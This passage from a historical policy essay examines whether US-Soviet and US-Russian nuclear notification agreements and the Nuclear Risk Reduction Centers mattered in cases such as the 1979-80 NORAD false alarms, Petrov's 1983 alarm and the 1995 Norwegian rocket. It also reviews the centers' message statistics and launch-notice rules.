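Washington was not relying on the notice alone. According to the same ABC report, American officials had told Ukraine and other partners in the preceding days that Russia might use this weapon. TASS reported that the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, Sabrina Singh, confirmed the brief advance warning and said the United States had not changed its nuclear posture. She also said it had seen no change in Russia's. The notice could explain the calm response, but the earlier intelligence could explain it just as well.

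The following week Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow would keep telling Washington about test launches to avoid "dangerous mistakes", according to Nukta's *Russia warns US against spiral of escalation* (2024). His promise covered only tests, and neither it nor the 1988 agreement commits Russia to announce another strike with the same missile. The Russian government still decides each time whether to give warning before it fires an intermediate-range missile in combat.

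### The cases compared

The table lists each case's grade on the four questions. "None known" means the documents and press reports described above do not mention an agreement.

| Case | Did the sender cite an agreement? | Did the message use an agreed channel? | Did it change what the other side did? | Would it have gone out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's reply, 25 October 1973 | Yes, Article II of the 1973 prevention agreement | No, it went to the Soviet embassy | No sign that the citation mattered | Yes, without the citation |
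| Hotline messages, 23–27 October 1973 | None known | Yes, the hotline | Somewhat; Kissinger used one to press Israel | Yes, through the embassies |
| Fire on K-219, October 1986 | None known | Unclear | Somewhat; it eased contact at the scene | Probably, because of Chernobyl and the summit |
| Submarine lost off Norway, April 1989 | None known | Unclear | No sign of it | Probably; Norway received a message too |
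| American alert, 11 September 2001 | No | Yes, the risk reduction centers | Unknown | Probably, but perhaps later |
| Oreshnik strike, November 2024 | No; Moscow said that none applied | Yes, the risk reduction centers | Unclear; Washington already expected a launch | Perhaps, by another channel |

In these cases, the channels have a better record than the written duties. Governments used the hotline and the centers when they had something to say, but the only sender known to have cited an agreement did so to accuse the other side. In most of these cases, the sender could hardly have kept the event secret. American aircraft were circling K-219, the 1973 alert was on the radio within hours, and nobody could have hidden the attacks of 11 September or a missile strike on a city. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would report something it could hide, such as a false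 alarm.

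## False alarms in which the agreements were not used

False alarms are a harder test of the 1971 accidents agreement, especially of Article 3, which requires each country to notify the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects. Both countries had serious false alarms between 1978 and 1983, but neither is known to have notified the other about any of them.

### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

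On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, the headquarters had scheduled a test of new warning software that month, which would simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack somehow reached the live screens. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

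The fullest official account is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom (1979), forwarded it with *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that something was wrong because the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers at NORAD noticed the same contradiction after about a minute.

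The Pentagon's command center still convened a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call among senior officers one level below the call that brings in the president. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard. By Brown's account, the officers concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that there was no attack.

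Other sources give a longer time. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data went out for three minutes, and that NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data first appeared. The National Security Archive also gives eight minutes and says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Both times could be right if Brown started counting when somebody raised the alarm, or stopped before NORAD's formal assessment.

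The accounts disagree more seriously about how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any of them to a higher alert. Forden writes that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had little to gain by misleading the president about an order that so many airmen would have received. Bomber crews did go to their planes during a false alarm the following June, so later writers may have mixed up the two events.

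On 28 November, the State Department sent American diplomats a version to give to the NATO allies (*Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, 1979) that was tidier than what Brown had told Carter.

| Question | What the allies heard | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take to dismiss the alarm? | Less than six minutes | Brown agrees; the Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes |
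| Why did fighters take off? | An alert "prior to that time" | The false alarm itself |
| Did the president's airborne command post take off? | Not mentioned | Yes, according to Brown and Forden |
| Did nuclear forces react? | No unit took any step toward a higher alert | Brown agrees; the Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees |

Pentagon officials had cleared the telegram, so its omission of the command post was probably deliberate. The sentence about the fighters may mean only that they got their orders before the commands had dismissed the data, which would be true. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, took it to refer to an earlier alert and objected that there had been none.

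Many accounts also say that Brzezinski almost telephoned Carter during this alarm to recommend retaliation. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, told the story in his memoirs after hearing it from Brzezinski. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. But Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and the Arms Control Association dates Odom's call to 3 June 1980. The false alarm that night started at about 2:26 a.m., and the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. Odom also wrote that he had listened in on the conference call that night. June is the more likely date, although Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits only November.

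Article 3 probably did not require a message on 9 November, since no sensor had detected an object. Washington could still have sent one voluntarily. Doing so during the alarm would have helped the Americans little, because they got a better answer from their own satellites and radars within a minute than Moscow could have given them in twenty. The Soviets, however, lacked information. A short explanation that afternoon would have been useful to them if they had noticed the fighters and the president's command post taking off.

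### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

American newspapers reported the alarm on 11 November. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed it, but Brezhnev wrote as though he had learned of it from the press. On 13 November Dobrynin brought Brezhnev's message to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who passed it to Carter the same day (Vance 1979).

The message began with "reports" that American systems had signaled a nuclear attack by mistake. Brezhnev called this "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was most troubled by reports that nobody had told the president or the secretary of defense. He wrote that the world could find itself on the brink of a precipice without American leaders knowing.

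Brezhnev was largely right about who had been told. Under White House procedures published by the National Security Archive, a Threat Assessment Conference did not include the president. Senator Gary Hart, who visited NORAD for a briefing that December, wondered why Carter and Brown had not been informed. The briefers answered that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Brezhnev was wrong to say that no other responsible official knew, but he had probably taken this from the American press. The New York Times, citing its sources, had reported that the warning was not urgent enough to justify notifying top officials.

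Brezhnev did not mention the 1971 accidents agreement or ask why Washington had not notified him, though doing so would have strengthened his complaint. Perhaps his advisers, too, thought the duty did not apply, and they may have preferred not to draw attention to Soviet alarms. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes two that closely resembled the American one. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a party official's visit, without telling his superiors. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command center called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real.

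Moscow is not known to have told Washington about either alarm, so Brezhnev was demanding a standard that his own forces had not met eight months earlier.

Officials in Washington argued for three weeks about how to answer Brezhnev's message. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that it was the start of a propaganda campaign, not a serious communication. As evidence, he attached a TASS commentary that took the same line as the message. He wanted a sharp reply because he expected the Soviets to stir up anti-nuclear groups in the United States and Europe.

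Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need to reply to Brezhnev. Odom reported this to Brzezinski, who wrote "he is right!!" in the margin. In a State Department (1979) memo of 16 November, Shulman wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn of a similar Soviet false alarm. If the United States had to answer, he wanted it to call Brezhnev's concern "understandable" and agree that there should be no errors in such matters.

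The Defense Department's draft became the basis of the reply instead. According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved a harsh version by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter, though he reportedly disliked it. On 4 December a State Department official read or handed it to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy, a much lower-level channel than a message between leaders. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. Later that month the Soviets answered that the reply was not satisfactory and that they had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

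The tone was sharp partly because NATO ministers were due to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The State Department expected Moscow to use the alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons and so influence the allies. That suspicion was reasonable, since the Soviet Union opposed the missiles and TASS had already reported the story. But Brezhnev's worry may still have been real, and Shulman was right to ask how Americans would have felt in his place.

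The Pentagon told the Dutch military attaché the main facts on 14 November because the Dutch defense ministry expected a question in parliament the next day. Moscow, which had complained the day before, waited until 4 December for a reply. Washington could evidently explain the alarm quickly when it wanted to. If it had voluntarily notified Moscow on 9 November, Brezhnev could hardly have complained about learning of the danger from newspapers, though the notice would not have stopped TASS from commenting.

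### The other serious alarms of 1979 and 1980

After more alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they found that between January 1979 and June 1980 duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events, including the November alarm, led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

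Another of the four false alarms occurred on 3 October 1979, when an Oregon radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described joining the conference call at 4 a.m. and hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. One of the three West Coast radars predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officers considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that the White House could have connected the president instantly, but only to data "on which no confident decision could have been made".

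Article 3 fits this alarm better than it fits the November one, but asking Moscow would have been pointless because the answer would have arrived well after the predicted impact, even if Washington had used the 1976 codes.

The March 1980 conference followed the launch of four Soviet submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the officers ended the call after five minutes, when they determined that the impact was in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. The 1971 agreement did not require notice because the missiles were not headed for the United States, but the 1988 launch agreement would have required it. With notice, American officers would probably still have checked the track, but they would have known that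 a training launch was planned. A notification agreement had a better chance of preventing this conference than any of the other three.

### June 1980

The alarms of 3 and 6 June came from a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, one screen showed 2,020 missiles on 28 May and another showed 9,000, both for a few seconds, and nobody took any action.

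On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes into the alarm, the same screen showed 2,020 missiles, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200. Shortly afterwards the display showed 220 missiles as already landed, which the officers could presumably tell was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

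The conference also triggered a standard procedure in the Pacific, where the regional command launched its own airborne command post. Officers had established that the warning was false before the aircraft took off, but it stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false readings returned on 6 June. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

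Officials outside the military heard that the alarms were much shorter. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Reginald Bartholomew (1980), who handled political-military affairs at the State Department, told Secretary of State Edmund Muskie on 10 June that each alarm had lasted about three minutes. He probably confused the length of the alarm with the time it took to recognize it as false. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) proposed telling the press that the right people had recognized the false indication within two or three minutes. That was probably true of most command posts, but it left out how long the crews stayed in their bombers.

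No sensor had detected anything in June either, so the legal argument that Article 3 required a message was as weak as in November 1979. A voluntary message would have been more useful this time, because on 3 June the bomber crews were on alert for about half an hour and a command aircraft was in the air for hours. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert on their own warning systems and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

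Washington did not yet know the cause, and a fact sheet that Carter saw on 5 June still listed it as undetermined (Brzezinski 1980). But the Americans could have told Moscow that a computer had failed and that they were not preparing an attack. On 6 June they knew what kind of fault it was and could have sent the same message within minutes.

Instead, the Soviets had to raise the alarms themselves. Foreign Minister Gromyko did so with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Muskie about them. Muskie answered that human judgment was a safeguard against a false signal starting a war. Bartholomew had predicted a Soviet complaint, and his memo covered allied reactions, press commentary and the chance of a sharper Soviet tone. He did not raise the idea of writing to Moscow first or mention the 1971 agreement. He did ask the Defense Department to tell the State Department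 directly about such incidents in future, which suggests that even American diplomats had not been getting prompt notice of American alarms.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a satellite system monitored by Stanislav Petrov and his crew falsely indicated a missile launch. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve many more missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable.

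Podvig thinks the usual story, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. He writes that the alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which received alarms with some regularity, and he has found no evidence that anyone there was prepared to treat it as an attack. He argues that even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. After that, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

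Podvig's argument rests on how the system was designed to work. As he points out, hardly any Soviet documents on such accidents are available, so the lack of evidence that commanders took the alarm seriously is not very reassuring. It is also unclear how the Soviet Union would have responded to a more convincing false alarm. Forden suggests that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Podvig's reading of the procedures makes this much less likely, though the Soviet Union had begun to prepare for a faster response in the early 1980s.

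Of the alarms caused by faulty data or equipment, this one most plausibly falls under Article 3, because a warning satellite had detected something real, sunlight reflected from high clouds, and reported it as missiles. The military also took the alarm seriously enough to set up a commission that reported to the defense minister, so Moscow could not easily have called it trivial. Still, Moscow is not known to have sent Washington a message about it. One of Podvig's main sources is a 1993 article in a Russian military history journal.

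During the alarm, Moscow could have asked Washington for clarification, but a frightened Soviet leader would have had little reason to believe the answer. Petrov already had much better evidence in a satellite picture that showed no missile.

Telling Washington afterwards would have been more useful, because American officials might have understood how easily a Soviet alarm could occur that autumn. But it would also have revealed that the newest Soviet warning satellites could mistake sunlight for missiles when the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a certain way. An enemy planning an attack could have used that information, so Soviet officers had a legitimate military reason to keep quiet, besides any embarrassment.

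### Able Archer

That November, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared it might be cover for a real attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the two countries had come dangerously close to nuclear war that year. The board had studied intelligence assessments and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but those officials knew only indirectly what Soviet leaders believed.

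The 1971 agreement did not cover a case like this. NATO's officers were practicing on paper, and there was no nuclear accident to report. The closest provision was Article 5, on unexplained nuclear incidents, but a scheduled exercise hardly fits that description. Moscow is not known to have invoked the article.

A notice that Able Archer was only an exercise would probably have reassured Soviet officers who feared a misunderstanding, but not those who suspected a planned surprise attack. To reassure the second group, NATO would have had to change something Soviet observers could see for themselves, such as how realistic the exercise was or which senior officials took part.

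### The Norwegian rocket

In 1995 a rocket launch caused a false alarm in Russia even though Norway had given notice of it. On 25 January scientists launched a Black Brant XII from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was the largest rocket yet launched from the site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. According to Forden, the rocket looked to radar crews like an American Trident missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

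Norway's notice included the areas where debris might fall, but Podvig thinks it most likely never reached the radar operators, or perhaps even their command center. Norway changed its procedures afterwards.

It is unclear how dangerous this well-known alarm was. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his command terminal, the Russian equivalent of the American nuclear briefcase, to confer with his generals. Forden accepts this and writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, but he also thinks Yeltsin's display must have shown that no such attack was heading for Russia. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminal. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The claim that Russia put its forces on high alert therefore depends heavily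 on Yeltsin's statement.

Neither the 1971 nor the 1988 agreement covered a Norwegian research rocket, so the episode did not violate either one. It does show that launch notices need to go directly to the officer at the radar. A later American plan for a joint warning center near Moscow went further by providing for shared data from warning systems. Forden reports that Defense Department officials admitted that in 1995 such a center would only have helped pass on the launch notice. He adds that Russia would never trust Washington to report its own attack.

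### Sagan and Blair on the danger inside the command systems

On Sagan's account, messages between governments could have done little about these alarms. He treats the failures of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which complicated and closely connected systems eventually produce. He attributes the false warnings to deeper flaws in the command system's design, not just to the wrong tape or cheap chip that officials blamed. A similar alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

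The details support him. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software and been refused for lack of money. It got one in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater note that the approvals, which normally took 12 to 18 months, took less than two. Until the June alarms, NORAD also could not see the warnings its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. Nobody had kept records of false messages from computers and communications equipment, which NORAD thought occurred two or three times a year.

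Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, was more worried about the launch plans tied to the warnings. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include the option of launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Blair argued that this weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. On this view, making missiles less ready for immediate launch would do more good than any notice to Moscow.

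Brown drew the opposite lesson, telling Carter that the November alarm was reassuring overall because people had recognized the error in time. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, though they warned that there would be more false alarms. In every case we know of, people caught the mistake. According to Podvig, when a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centers in the mid-1970s, the people at all but one recognized it as an error.

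This is a good record, but it comes from a small number of alarms, and most of them occurred when nobody expected a war. Petrov dismissed the warning partly for that reason. Human judgment was also less independent of the machines than Brown suggested. On 6 June the Strategic Air Command started its engines again because of the same fault that had occurred three days earlier. Afterwards the duty officer received new instructions that, under most conditions, he should check NORAD's display against data straight from the sensors. By June Brown himself called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one.

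If Sagan and Blair are right, the most relevant part of the 1971 agreement was Article 1, the promise to maintain and improve safeguards. The Americans did improve theirs after each alarm, but Brown and the two senators said the repairs were a response to the failures and the need for reliable warning, and did not mention the agreement. The repairs would almost certainly have happened without it.

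### Whether the silence was reasonable

Forden estimates that each of the best-known of these alarms lasted less than ten minutes. Defenders of the agreements can argue that this was too short for a message to matter. That is a strong reason for not asking the other side for clarification during an alarm, especially when an officer can check a second sensor in one minute. It does not explain why nobody sent word an hour or a day later. Nor does it apply to 3 June 1980, when American bomber crews were on alert for longer than an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target.

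They might also say that a message could have caused alarm, which is plausible during a warning. Soviet planners even considered exploiting that effect. According to Podvig, one 1980s idea was to switch on an automatic retaliation system in a crisis and tell the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike against the leadership. The leadership never adopted it. But a message saying that an alarm has ended and was caused by a computer is hardly threatening.

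In memos that are now public, American officials worried about propaganda, the missile decision and public confidence. They did not argue that a notice would frighten Moscow. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity", partly because of how the Soviets might see the incidents. A confidential message to Moscow would have avoided publicity as long as the Soviets did not publish it. After TASS took up Brezhnev's complaint, American officials had some reason to doubt that the Soviets would keep such a message quiet.

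The strongest defense of the failure to notify is that the agreement did not require notification in these cases. Article 3 applied only to events that could create a risk of nuclear war, and American officials insisted that none of the alarms had done so. Brezhnev's failure to cite the agreement supports this reading, since he had every incentive to accuse Washington of a violation. The defense is less persuasive for the Soviet satellite alarm and for the radar alarm of October 1979, when a warning system had detected an unidentified object and Odom thought he might have five minutes left.

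There is also no sign that anyone made this legal judgment at the time. The memos of 1979 and 1980 discuss the tone of the reply, the allies, the press and the computers in some detail, but not whether Article 3 required a message. Some of the papers are still heavily censored, so a lawyer may have considered this in a passage that has not been released. Otherwise, it seems that the officials did not think of the agreement, even though the codes for using it had come into force only two and a half years earlier.

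A clearer duty to report alarms would not have been much of a burden. If Washington had promised to tell Moscow within a day about every alarm that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, it would have sent four messages in the 18 months to June 1980, including one about the Soviet Union's own missiles.

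## What the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers achieved

The officials who handled the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 do not seem to have thought of notifying Moscow, perhaps because it was nobody's job. Blechman and Krepon wrote in 1986 that neither country had a single institution responsible for reducing nuclear risks, and that officials therefore kept putting more immediate concerns first. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, gave each country a permanent staff for part of this work, though a much smaller part than the centers' American sponsors had planned.

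### How the plan shrank

Senators Nunn and Warner wanted the two governments to use the centers for discussions as well as messages. In 1984, a year after their working group proposed the centers, the senators sponsored a resolution urging Reagan to negotiate their creation. The resolution warned that a nuclear confrontation could start in a growing number of ways, including misjudgment and terrorists' possession of nuclear weapons.

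Blechman and Krepon, who belonged to the working group, filled in many of the details in 1986. The two governments adopted few of them.

| Subject | Proposals of 1983 and 1986 | Agreement of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock staff | Specialists watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident | Staff send and receive messages |
| Nuclear doctrine and forces | Voluntary talks | Not included |
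| Nuclear terrorism | Joint planning beforehand, close contact during an incident | Not included |
| Direction | Foreign and defense ministers meet yearly to set an agenda | Not included |
| Foreign presence | Liaison officers from the other country's embassy, under escort | Not included |
| Notifications | The first task, with others to follow | The main task |

Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of keeping the centers small to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. They cite Mitchell Reiss and Blechman, who called his 1988 article about the centers "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk". The suspicion is plausible, since the idea for the centers came from the Senate, and a larger institution with a yearly agenda would have given senators more to press the administration about. But Blechman had helped design the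 larger version and was likely to be disappointed by a smaller one.

CIA reports from the time of the negotiations suggest instead that Moscow wanted to limit the centers' role. Experts from both countries met informally in Geneva in May and August 1986, according to the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The CIA reported that in the exploratory meetings the American delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. These reports are better evidence than outsiders' guesses about motives. Still, they come from within the administration that the critics suspected, and a delegation can suggest a role at an exploratory meeting without intending to fight for it.

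The Soviet position also explains only part of what was lost. It accounts for the missing notices about conventional exercises, but a limit to nuclear matters would still have allowed talks on nuclear doctrine and joint planning against nuclear terrorism. Either Moscow had other objections or Washington did not push very hard. Blechman and Krepon had already noticed that Soviet commentators were unsure what the centers would do and suspicious of American motives for proposing them. Each explanation is probably right about a different part of the plan.

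By the spring of 1987 the delegations had little left to dispute. They reached agreement in two days of talks that ended on 4 May, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1987), which thanked Nunn and Warner for their help. When the foreign ministers signed the accord that September, the Los Angeles Times called it "modest" in its headline and described the centers as an extension of the hotline.

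The centers came closer to what their sponsors had proposed as a first step than the table suggests. Blechman and Krepon had advised starting with "clearinghouse" functions, meaning exchanges of information that might reduce suspicion. They expected most of the work to be technical and to take place before any crisis, and they thought it unwise to use the centers to settle disputes. Blechman's complaint was therefore probably that the two governments had agreed on so little beyond notifications, not that the centers began with them.

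The smaller design also avoided some dangers. Blechman and Krepon admitted that the centers might give Moscow new ways to spread disinformation and gather intelligence, and might add to confusion about Soviet intentions. They thought skilled American officials could manage these risks. But two teams of experts talking freely during a crisis would have had many more chances to mislead each other, or to contradict their own leaders, than two offices exchanging dates and coordinates.

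### How a notification travels

Each type of notification between the centers follows a format that both governments agreed on beforehand, so the recipients know what information to expect and where to find it. For a missile test, the American center enters the details and sends them to the Russian center in the Ministry of Defense. When a Russian message arrives, the American staff translate it immediately and distribute it to the agencies that need it.

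The centers can send these messages without asking a senior official each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the messages as "in essence preauthorized", because the governments approved the exchange when they approved the treaty behind it. A hotline message needed the president's authorization, so the centers are much better suited to routine business. A Russian officer can also learn of an American missile test without having to interpret a message from the president.

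A person at each end responds to a test of the line every two hours, so an unnoticed failure would be discovered within two hours. That is soon enough for a launch notice due a day in advance, but less reassuring for an urgent message during a false alarm that may last only ten minutes.

Either center can also send a message that no treaty requires, as the American one did on 11 September 2001. The system flags such a message as special, and it should prompt urgent communication within the receiving government. The crisis teams that Blechman and Krepon proposed would have had experts on hand to interpret the message, whereas the centers that the governments built mainly pass it on.

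Getting a message quickly from the center to the people who need it therefore matters at least as much as getting it quickly across the ocean. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how fast the staff translate messages and send them to other agencies, but they give no figures. Even if Norway had sent its 1995 rocket notice to the Russian center, the staff there would still have had to forward it to the radar crews.

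### What the message counts measure

In its first year, the American center exchanged about 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under the 1988 launch agreement and the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Neither country tested nearly that many long-range missiles in a year, so most of the messages presumably concerned the INF Treaty.

The centers' work grew as governments signed more treaties. By its tenth anniversary, the American center had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, including ones on conventional forces and chemical weapons. In 2013 it added notices about cyber incidents. New START produced more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day.

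Jody Daniel, director of the American center, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov yearly figures for 2017 to 2022. The last column below covers the center's traffic with all its partners.

| Year | New START notifications sent to Russia | New START notifications received from Russia | Service and miscellaneous messages, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,172 | 1,035 | 10 |
| 2018 | 1,479 | 941 | 27 |
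| 2019 | 1,514 | 854 | 13 |
| 2020 | 1,295 | 825 | 12 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 677 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1,182 | 891 | 12 |

Any unusual message outside a treaty would presumably appear in the last column, along with notes about maintenance. In 2022 that column included 12 of roughly 5,000 messages, about one in 400. It must exclude the two-hourly tests, which alone would add more than 4,000 a year. Even if all 12 were warnings meant to prevent a misunderstanding, which is very unlikely, they would be a tiny part of the work. The American center spends nearly all its time helping governments carry out treaties.

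Russia sent about a third more New START notifications in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, than in 2021, so the notification routine survived a severe political break. Russia had not necessarily become more open, because the treaty required notices of particular events, such as certain movements of weapons, and more of these events would have produced more notices.

The published totals do not show how many launch notices there were, although these are the messages most likely to prevent a false alarm. The figures have no separate line for the 1988 launch agreement. The center probably counted launch notices under New START, which also provided for notice of missile tests.

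### What the 1988 launch agreement adds

Before 1988 the two governments had only partial rules about announcing missile launches. Besides the agreements of 1971 and 1972, they had signed the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, but it never entered into force. It would have required notice of multiple launches of intercontinental missiles, and of single launches that left the country's own territory. This requirement did not cover submarine missiles. In 1982, six years before the ministers signed, Reagan proposed announcing every long-range launch.

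The 1988 launch agreement replaced this patchwork with its 24-hour rule and assigned the notices to the new centers. The text, reprinted in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), gives the launching government some leeway. A notice stays valid for four days from the announced launch date, and the government need not send another if it delays the launch within those days or cancels it. The government also decides how large an impact area to announce.

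A warning crew may therefore know only that a missile could be launched from somewhere in a quarter of the Pacific during a four-day period. The impact area is probably the most useful item in the notice because the crew can check it, since radar can show within minutes roughly where a missile will land. If the missile is heading for the announced area, the notice was probably honest. An attacker could not easily use a test notice as cover, because the crew would see that the missile was heading for a city.

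The Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko told TASS in February 2026 that advance notice lets warning systems assess a launch beforehand and respond "in tracking mode", reducing the risk of mistaking it for a nuclear attack. Had notice been required when a Soviet submarine exercise alarmed American officers in March 1980, Moscow would have had to announce the impact area in Kamchatka at least a day in advance.

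The agreement does not cover shorter-range missiles, such as the one Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. It also did not clearly cover missiles converted to carry satellites, which look much like armed ones during the first minutes of flight. The START I treaty of 1991 added the converted missiles.

A Chinese test in July 2026 suggests what notice Washington might receive without such an agreement. China, which has no launch agreement with the United States, fired a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 kilometers east of Tonga, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China told several countries beforehand, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice. The State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the test and contained too few details.

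In August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. The Chinese ambassador rejected the statement as political and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary. China had sent a warning without being obliged to, but it was later and vaguer than the United States wanted. There is no sign that American crews mistook the missile for an attack. The extra hours of notice may make little difference when relations are calm enough.

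### Whether predictability lowers the risk

Gottemoeller and Zhukov base much of their case for the centers on predictability. They argue that daily messages get both bureaucracies used to sending accurate information and passing it on quickly, which could prove vital in a crisis. But they write that neither the number of notifications nor the centers' success in taking on new treaties shows by itself that the centers reduce nuclear risks. They also accept that the link between open communication and security is "not axiomatic", and say that whether the centers reduce risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

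Their two main examples do not test the argument well. The September 2001 message was unusual, and Norway's 1995 notice did not go through the centers. Neither shows whether years of routine notices had made anyone in Moscow or Washington calmer about a missile launch.

The argument is more convincing for launch notices, because each notice is more informative when a government announces its launches regularly. Suppose a government announces 95% of its tests, and an attacker would manage to send a matching false notice 5% of the time. When a warning crew detects a launch that matches a notice, the odds that it is a test rather than an attack rise by a factor of 19 (95 divided by 5). These numbers are invented and the effect does not depend on their exact values, but notices are useful evidence only if tests are much more likely than attacks to come with one.

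A strong habit of announcing launches also makes a missing notice more alarming. With the same numbers, a missing notice multiplies the odds that a launch is an attack by 19. If the government announced only half its tests, a missing notice would multiply those odds by less than two. A single launch in peacetime is very unlikely to be an attack, so the danger might be small even after a 19-fold increase, but in a crisis it might not be. Governments that rely on notices therefore have to make sure that none gets lost, which is a good reason to test the line so often.

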